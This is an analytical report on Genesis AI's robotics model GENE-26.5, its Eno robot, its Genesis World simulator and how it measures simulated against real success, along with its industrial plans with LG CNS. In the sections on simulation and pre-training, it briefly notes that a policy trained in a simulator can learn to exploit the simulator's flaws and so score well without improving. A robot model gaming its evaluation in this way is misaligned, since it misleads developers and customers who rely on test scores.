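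Factories automated circuit board assembly much earlier than wire harness assembly. Sundaram (2025), in *The Role of Automation & Robotics in Wire Harness Assembly*, attributes the difference to the intricate routing, bundling and securing that harnesses require. A circuit board is flat and stiff, so a machine can place each part at fixed coordinates. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of any rigid part. A cable needs far more because it can bend anywhere along its length. Modeling it as 20 short segments that can each bend in two directions adds about 40 numbers. Cables of the same type can also lie differently because of how they were coiled, and pulling one moves the others in the bundle.

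Tape adds another difficulty because it sticks to the cables, to itself and to the robot's fingers. It also has to stay tight, or it wrinkles and the cables can spread apart. If a robot wraps a bundle in tape 19 millimetres wide, with each turn covering half of the previous one, the tape advances about 1 centimetre per turn, so a 20-centimetre stretch needs about 20 turns. On each turn, one hand has to pass the roll around the bundle while the other keeps the cables from twisting.

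Older robot systems rely on detailed models of each part. He, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, describe one they built at the chip company Analog Devices to plug in the connectors of a cable harness. It located the board from printed markers, matched each connector to a computer drawing and, if a connector didn't go in, searched in a spiral until it did. The system worked under controlled conditions, but changes in lighting could disrupt it, and it took significant time to reprogram even for a similar connector with a different number of contacts. A learned model like GENE-26.5 might solve these problems.

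The Analog Devices team then switched to learned policies, which it tested on unplugging, cleaning and reinserting a data-centre cable. With one camera, the robot both grasped and inserted the connector in 36% of 48 attempts. The best policy, which used two camera views, reached 76%. The researchers left the neighbouring ports empty, partly because their two-fingered gripper could not work among tightly packed cables. A slimmer, jointed hand might help in such tight spaces.

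### Which parts of the harness job the robot did

Genesis AI calls wire harnessing a "holy grail task in the automotive industry". In the May film, the robot uses both hands to bundle cables, hang them on stands and wrap them in tape. Bundling and taping are part of real wire harnessing work, and they involve soft materials that conventional robots handle badly.

But the research post doesn't describe the robot inserting terminals, the small metal ends of the wires, into their plastic housings. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) identifies this step as a major bottleneck in harness production. People still do most of it by hand for flat ribbon cables, whose wires are joined side by side. The post also doesn't mention routing cables along a full-size harness board or testing the finished electrical connections.

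He and colleagues have designed a test that covers more of the work. It uses a car-harness board that costs a few hundred dollars at most. A robot has to route two harnesses through clips and plug in eight connectors, some partly hidden. Lights on six of the connectors show whether the electrical connection works. The researchers have not yet reported results for this test. Their robot inserted the simpler data-centre cable 76% of the time. At that rate for each connector, a robot that could not retry would get all eight right about 11% of the time (0.76⁸ ≈ 0.11).

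At the June demonstration, Eno also bundled wires and wrapped them with electrical tape. Humanoid.guide reports that the robot fumbled and then recovered. This is more encouraging for an employer than a flawless clip, because a robot that can correct its own mistakes needs less supervision. Neither this one recovery nor the wiring video that Chris Paxton discussed in July shows how often Eno fumbles or how long it takes to correct its mistakes.

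Eno would be strong enough for only parts of the job. Forbes gave its payload as roughly 3 to 5 kilograms per arm, while the complete harness of a large car can weigh tens of kilograms.

### Straws and handfuls of objects

To make the smoothie, the robot follows language instructions and handles solid, soft and liquid ingredients. It pours, blends and serves the drink in mid-air with both hands. Liquid keeps moving after the hand stops, which adds a type of uncertainty that the cable task lacks.

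In a follow-up clip, the robot takes a straw out of its plastic cover and turns it the right way round in one hand. Genesis AI describes both the straw and the cover as extremely fragile and translucent. Translucent objects are hard to locate because camera images partly show what is behind them, and light passing through them can cause errors in depth sensor readings. A thin straw also doesn't spring back once it kinks.

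A robot with a gripper can turn a straw by rotating its wrist or by putting the straw down and picking it up again. Turning an object within the hand is therefore most useful when the arm has little room to move, or when putting the object down would take too long or contaminate it.

Multi-object grasping has a more direct commercial purpose. The robot picks up four objects with one hand and sorts them into bins, which Genesis AI presents as an efficiency gain over grippers. As a hypothetical example, if the arm took 1.5 seconds to travel each way between the objects and the bins, 1 second to grasp each object and half a second to release it, a gripper carrying one object at a time would need 18 seconds for four. A hand carrying all four together would need about 9 seconds, if the objects were close together and so were the bins.

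The hand saves less time if it has to work slowly to avoid dropping what it already holds. If this adds 3 seconds to each grasp after the first, the hand takes 18 seconds, the same as the gripper. Genesis AI has not published a comparison with a gripper.

### What an employer would need to know

*Physical AI* (2026) defines measures for comparing robots on the same work. Task success is the share of attempts that end in a valid completed task, with human assistance reported separately. Effective throughput is the number of valid outputs per scheduled hour, counting time lost to stops and recovery. The developer should also report how often people intervene and how long recovery takes.

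A slower robot can produce more if it fails less often. Suppose one robot tapes a bundle in 60 seconds but fails 10% of the time, and each failure stops it for five minutes while a worker clears the tape. It produces about 36 good bundles an hour. A robot that takes 72 seconds but fails only 1% of the time produces about 47.

| Task | What Genesis AI showed | What an employer would need |
|---|---|---|
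| Pipetting | The sequence at normal speed with one tube | Samples per hour, error in volume, spills and leaking caps, hours between interventions |
| Wire harnessing | Bundling, hanging and taping | Time per harness, share passing inspection, hours between interventions, ability to insert terminals |
| Smoothie and straw | One drink and one straw flip | Drinks per hour, spills and bent straws, cleaning time, hours between interventions |
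| Four-object grasping | Four objects sorted into bins | Objects per hour compared with a gripper, drops and wrong bins, hours between interventions |

Small error rates matter in a laboratory because a patient's sample may be hard to replace. If each of the eight steps in the pipetting sequence succeeded 99% of the time and every failure ruined the sample, a laboratory processing 200 samples a day would lose about 15. To lose no more than two a day, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.9% of the time.

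Forbes reported that Eno's battery lasts around four to six hours, so an eight-hour shift would require recharging, a battery change or a power cable. The company described these specifications as provisional. Pei found no peer-reviewed study of whether dexterous manipulation pays for itself, so employers have little independent evidence on cost.

Zhou told Fast Company Middle East, in the article *The anti-humanoid*, that Genesis AI would use its first deployments to improve reliability, and that serious large-scale deployment might be about a year and a half away.

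### Robots that have worked longer shifts

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has published more about its robots' working hours and accuracy than Genesis AI has, though for simpler work. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line in Nanchang, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). They loaded, unloaded and moved materials to within 1 millimetre, and AgiBot says they sorted good products from faulty ones with 100% success.

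These are company figures too, and they don't include the number of tablets or how often people stepped in. Loading a production line also involves stiff parts in predictable places. Industry executives say in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) that such machines still struggle when a task departs from its programmed routine, as work with loose cables and tape constantly does.

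In November 2026 AgiBot tested robots on more varied work. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) reports that six robots worked 24-hour shifts in a Shanghai convenience store, where they served customers, made drinks, restocked shelves and cleaned. The company streamed the test, so viewers could see any failures.

AgiBot's factory project also suggests that training is only part of the work of deploying a robot. Its first workstation took about four months to start operating, and later copies took one to two weeks each. Genesis AI may be able to teach GENE-26.5 a new skill with an hour of robot data, but a factory would still have to connect the robot to its production line, make the area safe for workers and test the robot over many shifts.

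## How Genesis AI tests the model in simulation

Genesis AI relies heavily on its own simulator, Genesis World, because developers want to test a robot model after every change to its data or design. Robotics and Automation News reports the company's example of an object-handling test with about 40,000 attempts. One robot would need about 166 hours, or nearly a week of nonstop work, to finish the test. A cluster of GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, can finish it in simulation in about 30 minutes.

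The estimate for the physical robot allows only 15 seconds per attempt, which leaves little time to put the objects back. Testing an earlier robot model, OpenVLA, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts, or 2.4 minutes each, according to *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026). At that rate, 40,000 attempts would take 1,600 hours.

Tests need many attempts because luck can hide small differences between models. If one model succeeds 60% of the time and another 65%, a developer needs about 1,500 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At 15 seconds per attempt, one comparison takes more than six hours per model.

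A simulator can save this time without running each robot faster than real time. At normal speed, 332 virtual robots working in parallel would complete 166 hours of work in half an hour. Genesis AI has not said how many GPUs it uses, so the cost of a test is unknown.

### Contact, images and control

For testing, Genesis World has to reproduce how objects touch, what the cameras record and how the robot responds to commands.

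A simulator calculates motion in small time steps. If each step is a hundredth of a second, a fingertip moving at half a metre per second travels 5 millimetres per step, so in a crude simulation it can pass through an eggshell. Genesis World can use incremental potential contact, a method that prevents objects from overlapping. The standard version adds an energy that rises steeply as two surfaces approach, which makes tight contacts slow to calculate. In its simulator post, Genesis AI describes replacing that energy with contact forces that the program corrects after each round of calculation. The company reports that this is up to 103 times faster in complex scenes.

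Robot joints complicate contact further. Suppose the motors alone would close a finger by 5 millimetres, but a cup blocks it after 3. Some simulators calculate the joints and the contacts in turns, which can leave the two results inconsistent. Genesis World can solve them together by adding this term to the energy that it minimises:

K = ½ (δ − δ̃)ᵀ M (δ − δ̃)

Here δ̃ is the joint movement the robot would make if it touched nothing, δ is the movement it actually makes, and M describes how hard each joint is to accelerate. If nothing is in the way, the best solution is δ = δ̃. When a cup blocks the finger, the finger stops short, and heavier parts of the robot depart less from their intended movement. Genesis World offers three contact methods, but the company does not say which one it uses for its tests.

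The images come from a program called Nyx, which traces light as it bounces around a scene. Nyx is designed to draw a full high-definition image in 4 milliseconds or less on a high-end consumer graphics card. Genesis AI builds the scenes from scans of real objects and workspaces. Using a measure called FID, it reports a 45% smaller gap between simulated and real images than the next-best simulator, which it does not name. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, so it covers appearance but not physics. Ma and colleagues studied simulators that generate video and found that the best ones for judging policies followed the robot's actions faithfully over long runs, even if others looked more realistic.

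Genesis AI also copies the controller that runs on its physical robots into its simulator, including the controller's timing and delays. To find mismatches, engineers start the simulator and a physical robot from the same position and run them side by side. They can feed the policy camera images and joint readings from either one, or a blend of both. For example, if the policy misses a cup only when given simulated images, the fault is probably in those images.

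### The claim of 430,000 times real time

The simulator attracted attention for its speed long before the company used it to test GENE. Its academic developers released it as Genesis in December 2024 and reported speeds of up to 43 million frames per second. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* noted that this applied to simple simulations. The two figures imply 100 frames per simulated second, so one second of computing would produce about five days of robot experience, added up over many scenes running in parallel.

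Stone Tao, a developer of the competing simulator ManiSkill, disputed the claim. The Genesis team published its test scripts with a long reply, which included a response to a blog post that described the simulator as 150 times slower than claimed. Even at that speed, it would run at about 290,000 frames per second, or 2,900 times real time.

In the reply, the team confirmed that it had measured the release figure for a robot arm in a static setting. The arm held still and touched nothing, so the simulator had almost no contact to compute, and the scene had little in common with manipulation. The team added tests in which the arm moved at random, collided with things, or shook a ball or cube it had grasped, and compared the results with two established simulators, Isaac Gym and MuJoCo MJX.

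Physics speed is also unlikely to limit Genesis AI's tests. If 332 virtual robots each have three cameras taking 30 pictures a second, the simulator has to draw about 30,000 pictures a second. At 4 milliseconds each, that would occupy about 120 graphics cards, not counting the computing needed to run GENE. Smaller pictures would need fewer graphics cards.

Accuracy matters more for testing. For *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes, repeated this 16 times, and compared the cubes' final positions with seven simulators' predictions. ManiSkill came closest, with an average mismatch of 2.5 centimetres, followed by MJX at 4.0. Genesis World did worse than both, but the researchers tested version 0.3.11, which predates the 1.0 release.

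Zhang and colleagues also found that GPU simulators can give different results when they repeat the same scene. Genesis AI says its own evaluations are identical to the last bit from run to run, though this may depend on the machine. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) reports that several other simulated robot tests repeated exactly on one computer but diverged on another with a different graphics card.

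### Why simulated data stays out of pre-training

Genesis AI pre-trains its models without simulated data because a model trained and tested in the same simulator may score better only because it has adapted to the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated cups slide too easily, the model may learn to push them too gently, which would raise its simulated score but make it worse at handling real cups.

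The company also has practical reasons. It can collect enough real data for now, and a simulator alone isn't enough to produce useful simulated data. Its software can already create tasks, set the criteria for success and generate the movements, but the results still need a lot of work to resemble what robots encounter in real workplaces.

Genesis AI plans to eventually train models in simulation too, letting them practise by trial and error across thousands of tasks, as its piano policy did for single pieces. It would then have to check the simulator again, because a model trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found this problem in robot navigation.

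In its May post on the model, Genesis AI wrongly wrote that earlier simulated tests of robotics foundation models had required training on a mixture of real and simulated data. Li and colleagues had already used about 1,500 episodes to test several general-purpose policies trained on real data. They adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded commands as the real one did, and placed photographs of the real background behind it. Genesis AI cites their paper in its later post as the source of one of its measures.

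### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation is the way to test a policy that takes the fewest resources, and it needs no simulator. The developer shows the policy a moment from a recording it has not trained on, then compares its predicted movement with what the person or robot in the recording did next. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy controls a real or simulated robot and must respond to the results of its own movements.

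If a policy moves the hand 1 millimetre too far left with every movement, its open-loop error stays at 1 millimetre because each prediction starts from the correct position in the recording. In a closed-loop test, 30 such movements put the hand 3 centimetres off course unless the policy corrects itself.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, showed that open-loop scores can be misleading. He trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 unseen recordings with the results of 930 attempts on a physical arm. Among the versions with the most training data, ranking the policies by open-loop error almost reversed their ranking by success on the arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In nearly all its failed attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The recordings could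 not reveal this fault because the person in them always moved.

Part of that reversal came from scoring some policies further into the future than others. But two policies that Cowling scored equally far ahead had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, yet succeeded 38% and 73% of the time. In trials where the arm started moving, they succeeded 71% and 73% of the time. Open-loop scores could therefore still indicate how well a policy handled the ball, but they did not reflect how often the arm failed to start.

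### How results changed with scale

Genesis AI published two scaling results in May 2026. In the first, which used open-loop evaluation, larger models and more computing power consistently reduced the validation loss, which is the model's error on recordings not used in training. The larger models also levelled off at a lower loss.

GENE-26.5 learns by flow matching, so its loss probably measures how well it predicts the path from noise to a movement, rather than the accuracy of the movement itself. In Cowling's tests, the loss of one flow-matching policy on unseen recordings at least doubled during training, while its movements stayed as accurate or improved. His policies were trained on at most 200 demonstrations, few enough for a network to memorise, so a model with far more data may behave differently. Still, a falling loss alone does not show that a robot will complete more tasks.

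The second result came from closed-loop tests in Genesis World. Without task-specific training, models with more pre-training data succeeded more often at simulated tasks. Each point on the chart covers 200 test set-ups and more than 150 hours of robot time. At 15 seconds per attempt, that is at least 36,000 attempts, close to the company's example of 40,000. The whole chart represents 2,700 hours, so it has at most 18 points.

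| | First chart | Second chart |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Model size and computing power | Amount of pre-training data |
| What the company measures | Validation loss | Simulated success without task-specific training |
| Result | Loss falls | Success rises |
| Values stated in the text | None | Amount of testing, but no success rates |

The second result is hard to interpret because the post omits the success rates. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 70% to 90% would both show that data helps, but only the rise to 90% would suggest a model close to practical use. The post also does not state how quickly the gains shrink as data grows, which an investor would need to know to estimate the cost of reaching, say, 99%.

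In its later simulator post, Genesis AI describes a finer set of tests that change one condition at a time:

- **Visual:** the lighting, background or camera position.
- **Behavioural:** the placement of objects, the robot's configuration, or a combination that the model has not met.
- **Semantic:** the wording of an instruction or the order of steps.

The score is the share of its normal performance that a model keeps after the change. A model that falls from 80% to 60% under new lighting scores 75%. The score helps the company decide what data to collect next, but a weak model can score higher than a better one. A model that falls from 20% to 18% scores 90%, even though it still performs much worse than the first.

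### Comparing simulated and real success

Simulated scores are of little use unless they track results on physical robots. Genesis AI tested whether they do with the three models it calls Small, Medium and Large. It ran 200 episodes of each of 14 tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. If every model ran 200 episodes of every task, the real-robot tests took 8,400 episodes.

The company reports two measures of agreement. The first is the Pearson correlation:

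r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is a real success rate, yᵢ is the matching simulated one, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The value of r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. Genesis AI found an r of 0.8996, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7439 to 0.9314. It calculated the interval by bootstrapping, redrawing the data at random a million times and recalculating r each time.

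Elsewhere in the post, Genesis AI rounds the result to 89%, and Robotics and Automation News repeated that figure. It is a correlation, not the percentage of the time that the simulator is right. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight line accounts for about 81% of the variation in success rates, or 55% at the lower end of the interval.

The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), comes from Li and colleagues. It checks whether the simulator puts models in the right order, and counts a mistake more heavily when the models' real success rates are further apart. For example:

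| Model | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real gap to a model in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 66% | 0.10 |
| C | 70% | 64% | 0.10 |

The simulator correctly ranks A last but puts B ahead of C. B and C are 10 percentage points apart in reality, so each gets a violation of 0.10. The average over the three models is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.067. A perfect ranking scores 0. The Pearson correlation for the same numbers is about 0.82.

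Genesis AI's MMRV was 0.0166, with an interval from 0.0102 to 0.0474. Lower is better, but the measure is always small when the models perform alike. If three models' true success rates are 60, 61 and 62%, and the simulator ranks them in reverse order, the MMRV is still 0.017. The company's text does not give the three models' success rates, so a reader can't tell from the MMRV alone how hard the models were to rank.

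The company also does not explain which success rates it used to calculate the correlation. If it used one average per model, it had only three data points, which is very few. It may instead have used all 42 combinations of model and task. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from people, similarly pools 16 combinations of method and task. In that case, a high correlation may partly reflect that hard tasks are hard both in simulation and in the real world. Suppose that in real-world tests, model A beats model B by 90% to 80% on an easy task and by 30% to 20% on a hard one, but in simulation the results are reversed. The correlation is still 0.95, even though the simulation ranks the two models wrongly on both tasks. The low MMRV makes such a failure less likely here, provided that the models' success rates differed enough.

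Genesis AI made the same comparison with open-loop scores, which did not reflect the models' real differences. This result agrees with Cowling's and is a good argument for closed-loop testing. The company still uses open-loop scores to catch obvious faults.

### Absolute success, new tasks and other robots

A simulator can rank models perfectly and still give success rates far from the real ones. If real success rates are 40, 60 and 80% and simulated ones are 20, 30 and 40%, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. A factory manager would want to know how far off the simulator is on average. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on surgical robots, reports this as mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success, which would be −30 percentage points in this example. Genesis AI does not report this measure. Li and colleagues say their aim is to compare policies, not to reproduce real success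 rates or replace real tests.

The result also covers only 14 tasks, which the company chose and does not identify in the text. The study therefore gives no particular reason to trust a simulated score for cracking an egg or taping a cable bundle. A simulator can also work well for the models its developers used while improving it but less well for later ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such a simulator may misrank a policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the simulation.

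Genesis AI matched the simulator to its own cameras, motors and control software, so other laboratories cannot assume that the 0.8996 figure applies to their robots. A laboratory with a different arm would have to redo the matching and run its own comparison with real attempts.

Outsiders also can't easily check the original study. In the GitHub discussion *which parts of the Genesis World 1.0 blog*, a user searched the public code for the parts used to produce the results but could not find the large-scale testing software, the scripts that calculate the correlation, or models of several robot hands. A maintainer confirmed the user's analysis and said there was no plan to release the testing software or the hand models, but offered to see what could be done about the correlation scripts and the speed benchmarks.

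*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops a method for correcting a simulator's bias with a small number of real attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated attempts. In 100 matched attempts, it succeeds 66 times in simulation and 58 times in reality. The developer subtracts the 8-point difference and estimates real success at 62%. Having only 100 real attempts still limits the estimate's precision. In one of the paper's tests, the outcomes of matched real and simulated attempts were almost uncorrelated, and adding more simulation did not help. Genesis AI's correlation compares success rates, so it does not show whether the outcomes of individual attempts match.

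### Simulators that generate video

Genesis World simulates physics using rules that people wrote. Several groups instead test policies inside world models that generate video. These models need only a starting picture, whereas Genesis AI has to build each scene and set the properties of its objects.

Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) at the video-generation company Runway tested eight policies this way in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*. Each policy responded to the generated images for up to 30 seconds. About ten people graded each of 1,450 videos for progress on the task. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst policies but swapped the order of some similar ones in between. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement for six policies with its simulator, HF-WM. That test was easier because HF-WM received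 movements the policies had already chosen, so the policies did not have to react to its images.

| Simulator | Type | Policies compared | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis World | Physics | 3 | 0.90 | 0.017 | Genesis AI |
| GWM-Robotics | Video | 8 | 0.95 | 0.033 | Chen and colleagues |
| HF-WM | Video | 6 | 0.98 | 0.002 | *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* |

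These numbers can't be used to rank the simulators, because the tasks and policies differ. Runway's tests used a single arm at a table, and success is probably easier to predict for a gripper than for a hand with 20 joints.

Video simulators tend to show a robot succeeding when it should have failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models showed completed tasks after failed grasps. On the trend line for those models, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%. Other models are too pessimistic. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested one that had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. Both papers judged accuracy against a physics simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's video simulator also predicted lower success rates than its real robots achieved.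 The simulator's clips lasted only eight seconds.

Speed is now less of an obstacle. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated a public comparison of eight policies in 100 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), a successor to the simulator in Genie Envisioner, generates about 11 frames a second on one H100. It also estimates the robot's joint positions and automatically assesses whether the robot succeeded.

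Physics simulators have an advantage over video simulators for a model like GENE, whose design includes touch. Genesis World can calculate contact forces and simulate touch sensors, while a video simulator mainly produces pictures. Genesis AI plans to combine the two approaches, using its recordings of human work to make the physics more realistic.

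## The plan to sell GENE to industry, from other makers' robots to Eno

Genesis AI has matched its simulator and control software to its own robots, but it launched GENE-26.5 as a model that could also run other companies' robots. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn on 7 May 2026, the company was in advanced talks with potential customers in France, Germany and Italy. The company said it was already signing customers but declined to name them. Vivian Sun said engagements would typically run three to five years, depending on the client.

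Long contracts suit this kind of product because much of the work comes at the start. AgiBot's first factory workstation took about four months to begin operating, which would be a ninth of a three-year contract.

### The case for European factories

Dawn reported that in May Genesis AI was targeting carmakers, electronics and drug manufacturers, and logistics firms. Ordinary robots do badly at some jobs in these industries, including wire harnessing, because the work is delicate or keeps changing. Théophile Gervet said the company was putting Europe first because of the region's talent and industrial base. Dawn linked the launch to Europe's push to rebuild its industry and rely less on Asian manufacturing. It also reported that the German parts maker Schaeffler expected its robotics orders to reach hundreds of millions of euros by 2030, which suggests growing demand for robots but not necessarily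 for GENE-26.5.

The reindustrialisation argument is that manual work tends to move to countries with low wages, and that robots make wages matter less. Whether the work would return to Europe depends on what the robot costs. Suppose a wire harness takes two hours of labour, which costs $60 in Western Europe at $30 an hour and $10 abroad at $5 an hour. A robot that costs $12 an hour and takes three hours would cut the European cost to $36. That is still $26 more than the labour abroad, so savings on shipping, tariffs or delays would have to cover the difference.

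The argument also had a weakness in May, because the hands in the company's film were probably Wuji hands from China. A factory that bought the same equipment would still have depended on Asia for a key part. Marchandon and Sterling report that Genesis AI now designs its own motors, gearboxes and hands. However, a company can design a part in one country and have it made in another.

### From a universal model to a complete robot

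When Genesis AI came out of stealth in July 2025, it described its product mainly as software. *Genesis AI Announces $105M Funding to Develop a Universal Foundational Model* (2025), investor Alven's copy of the announcement, sets out plans for a universal robotics model and a "horizontal platform", meaning one that serves many industries. In the version AAP carried, the company blamed the limits of industrial robots on brittle, narrow software. It estimated that physical labour contributes $30–40 trillion to the world economy and that more than 95% of that labour is not automated.

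Hardware was not a complete afterthought, because both versions of the announcement already used the term "full-stack", which covers the robot as well as its software. But over the next 16 months the company's own hardware became a much larger part of the offer, and the first market moved from Europe to the United States:

| Date | What Genesis AI offered or planned | First market |
|---|---|---|
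| July 2025 | A universal model and a platform for robotics AI | All physical labour, with no region singled out |
| May 2026 | GENE-26.5 for a range of robots, with the company's own hand and glove | Europe |
| June 2026 | Eno, a complete robot that runs GENE | LG's operations in the United States |
| November 2026 | More Eno robots, and more data to train them | The United States, then Europe more broadly |

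In May, Gervet said Europe was the priority. But in November, Zhou Xian told Reuters that Genesis AI was initially prioritising the United States, where it planned to use American contract manufacturers, build a local supply chain and find customers. Marchandon and Sterling name no customer in France, Germany or Italy. The talks there may be continuing in private, or may have led to some of the tests now under way.

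### Eno

Genesis AI unveiled Eno on 16 June 2026. It has a wheeled base, a folding tower, and two arms with the company's own hands, but no head or legs. Marchandon and Sterling compare the three segments of its body to oversized playing cards that unfold to roughly human height. When folded, it is about the size of a checked suitcase, according to urdesignmag's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Rejects the Humanoid Playbook*.

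The wheels were partly a response to demand. Urdesignmag reports that industrial customers had asked for a robot that could move through ordinary warehouse aisles and stay out of the way between shifts. eWeek's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs* (2026) adds that wheels are easier to stabilise and power than legs. They can't climb stairs, but most factories and warehouses have flat floors. Zhou told Forbes that a version with legs would come later.

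Zhou considers a head little more than a place to put cameras, and each of Eno's hands already has a camera. People nearby may find it harder to guess what a robot without a face is about to do. The company therefore plans an optional chest screen that shows Eno's next actions, but had not built one when Forbes visited, according to Humanoid.guide.

Humanoid.guide lists Eno with a payload of 12 kilograms and a battery life of eight hours. Forbes' provisional figures are lower, at 3 to 5 kilograms per arm and four to six hours, so two arms lifting a box together could manage about 10 kilograms at most. The Humanoid.guide list is hard to trust because it also gives the whole robot 40 degrees of freedom. Eno's two hands have 20 each, which would leave none for the arms and the tower.

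Genesis AI claimed more for GENE with Eno than it had in May. In the May film the model carried out set tasks, and a separate program planned the moves for the Rubik's cube. In June the company wrote that Eno could take a high-level goal, remember what it had done, and manage a whole job such as keeping a production line stocked, but it published no test of this. Restocking a line for a shift would be a much harder test than the four-minute meal, because the robot would have to detect shortages and recover from mistakes for hours.

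### The partnership with LG CNS

Eno's first named partner is LG CNS, the technology services company of South Korea's LG group. It already installs robots and software for industrial customers, which a young company like Genesis AI would otherwise have to learn to do itself. Genesis AI's *Partnering with LG CNS to Scale General-Purpose Robotics Across Enterprise Operations* (2026) sets out the work in three phases:

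1. **Evaluation.** The two companies look across LG CNS's customers, including other LG businesses, for jobs where Eno's hands would be useful. They then write a rollout plan.
2. **Pilot.** They try the robot on real work and develop a standard procedure for documenting a job, collecting data, training the model further and checking the results.
3. **Rollout.** They install robots at LG companies and other customers in manufacturing, logistics and similar sectors.

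The evaluation starts with LG's operations and LG CNS's industrial customers in the United States. Shin (2026) reports in *LG CNS to Develop Commercial Model for General-Purpose Robots with Genesis AI* that LG CNS will connect the robots to existing business processes. For instance, a robot that restocks a production line needs to receive orders from the factory's software and report when a part runs out.

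The announcement does not give the number of robots, the price or the name of the factory. It describes an agreement to find out whether Eno is useful, with a large rollout as the eventual goal. A customer could complete the first two phases and decide not to buy anything.

LG CNS also works with other robotics companies. In June 2025 it partnered with Skild AI, an American company, and LG's venture capital arm invested in Skild, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG CNS Moves to Lead 'Physical AI' Era*. Yeon (2026) reports that LG CNS has also invested in the American humanoid maker Dexmate and developed a platform that manages different types of robots together. If Eno performs poorly at a job, LG CNS may be able to offer the customer another robot. This makes the partnership less secure for Genesis AI, but it would also be better evidence of Eno's quality if LG CNS chose to expand the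 partnership.

The pilot could also test one of the company's main commercial claims. Genesis AI says that each new task takes GENE less data and time than the last, so installations should speed up as the partnership grows, but it does not say by how much. If the first task took ten hours of robot data and each later task took 20% less than the one before, the tenth would take about 1.3 hours, and all ten would take about 45 hours, compared with 100 with no saving. If the saving were only 2% per task, all ten would take about 91 hours. Genesis AI and LG CNS could show how large the saving is by publishing the hours for each task in order, as long as the easiest tasks did not come last.

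### A model for any robot or a matched system

Genesis AI says GENE can run many kinds of robot, but it also says that a robot performs well only when its hands, data, control software and model fit together.

GENE could work on many robots because it learns mostly from recordings of people, and the company says the model does not depend on a single robot body. In principle, what it learns about how an egg breaks or a cable bends is useful to any robot, after a little training on that machine. A factory could then keep the robots it already owns, and Genesis AI could add a customer without building robots for it.

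Genesis AI more often argues for a matched system. Gervet said in the May press release that controlling every layer gives the company "a huge competitive advantage" because it opens up far more data. In its research post, the company makes the same argument for the hands and the control software. In June, Zhou went further, calling "a single, comprehensive system" part of the only path to a useful robot (The Robot Report, *Genesis AI launches Eno general-purpose robot*, 2026).

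If the company is right about matching, a customer's existing robot would benefit from only part of its data:

| Customer's robot | What should carry over from human recordings | What Genesis AI would probably have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with a two-fingered gripper | Knowledge of objects and instructions, and the path of the wrist | Robot data for the gripper, and new methods for tasks that people do with several fingers |
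| Arm with another maker's five-fingered hand | The same, plus most finger movements | Retargeting, robot data, and conversion of touch readings if the hand has sensors |
| Eno | The same, plus touch, with little conversion | Robot data for the hardest skills |

The arm's control software could be an obstacle in the first two cases. In Genesis AI's circle-drawing test, the arm strayed about ten times as far from its path with its supplier's default controller as with Genesis AI's software. With an error that large, the arm couldn't reliably put a pipette into a tube. A customer might therefore have to let Genesis AI replace the controller, which could affect the manufacturer's warranty and safety approvals.

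The two arguments are compatible if GENE works on many robots but works best on Eno. The size of that difference would affect whether customers buy Eno. If GENE completed a job 95% of the time on Eno and 93% of the time on a factory's existing robot, few managers would pay for new hardware. If it completed the job only 60% of the time on the existing robot, the model would be almost worthless without Eno.

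### Evidence from other makers' hardware

The May film is the best evidence that GENE can control machines Genesis AI did not build. Genesis AI was not yet using its own hand, and the arms came with another supplier's controller. The company says GENE also controls Eno, so the model family has probably controlled at least two different hands.

Genesis AI prepared the May robots itself by replacing the controller, choosing the hands and collecting robot data for the difficult skills. A factory that already owns a robot may have a different hand, different cameras and no time to collect data. The company has not published results from such a robot, or a comparison of the same tasks on robots from several makers.

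Other developers have published more than Genesis AI about moving a model between robot bodies. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never trained on laundry. Google DeepMind (2026) says its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Genesis AI's figure of up to an hour of robot data is for learning a new skill on a robot the company already knows, not for adapting to a new body.

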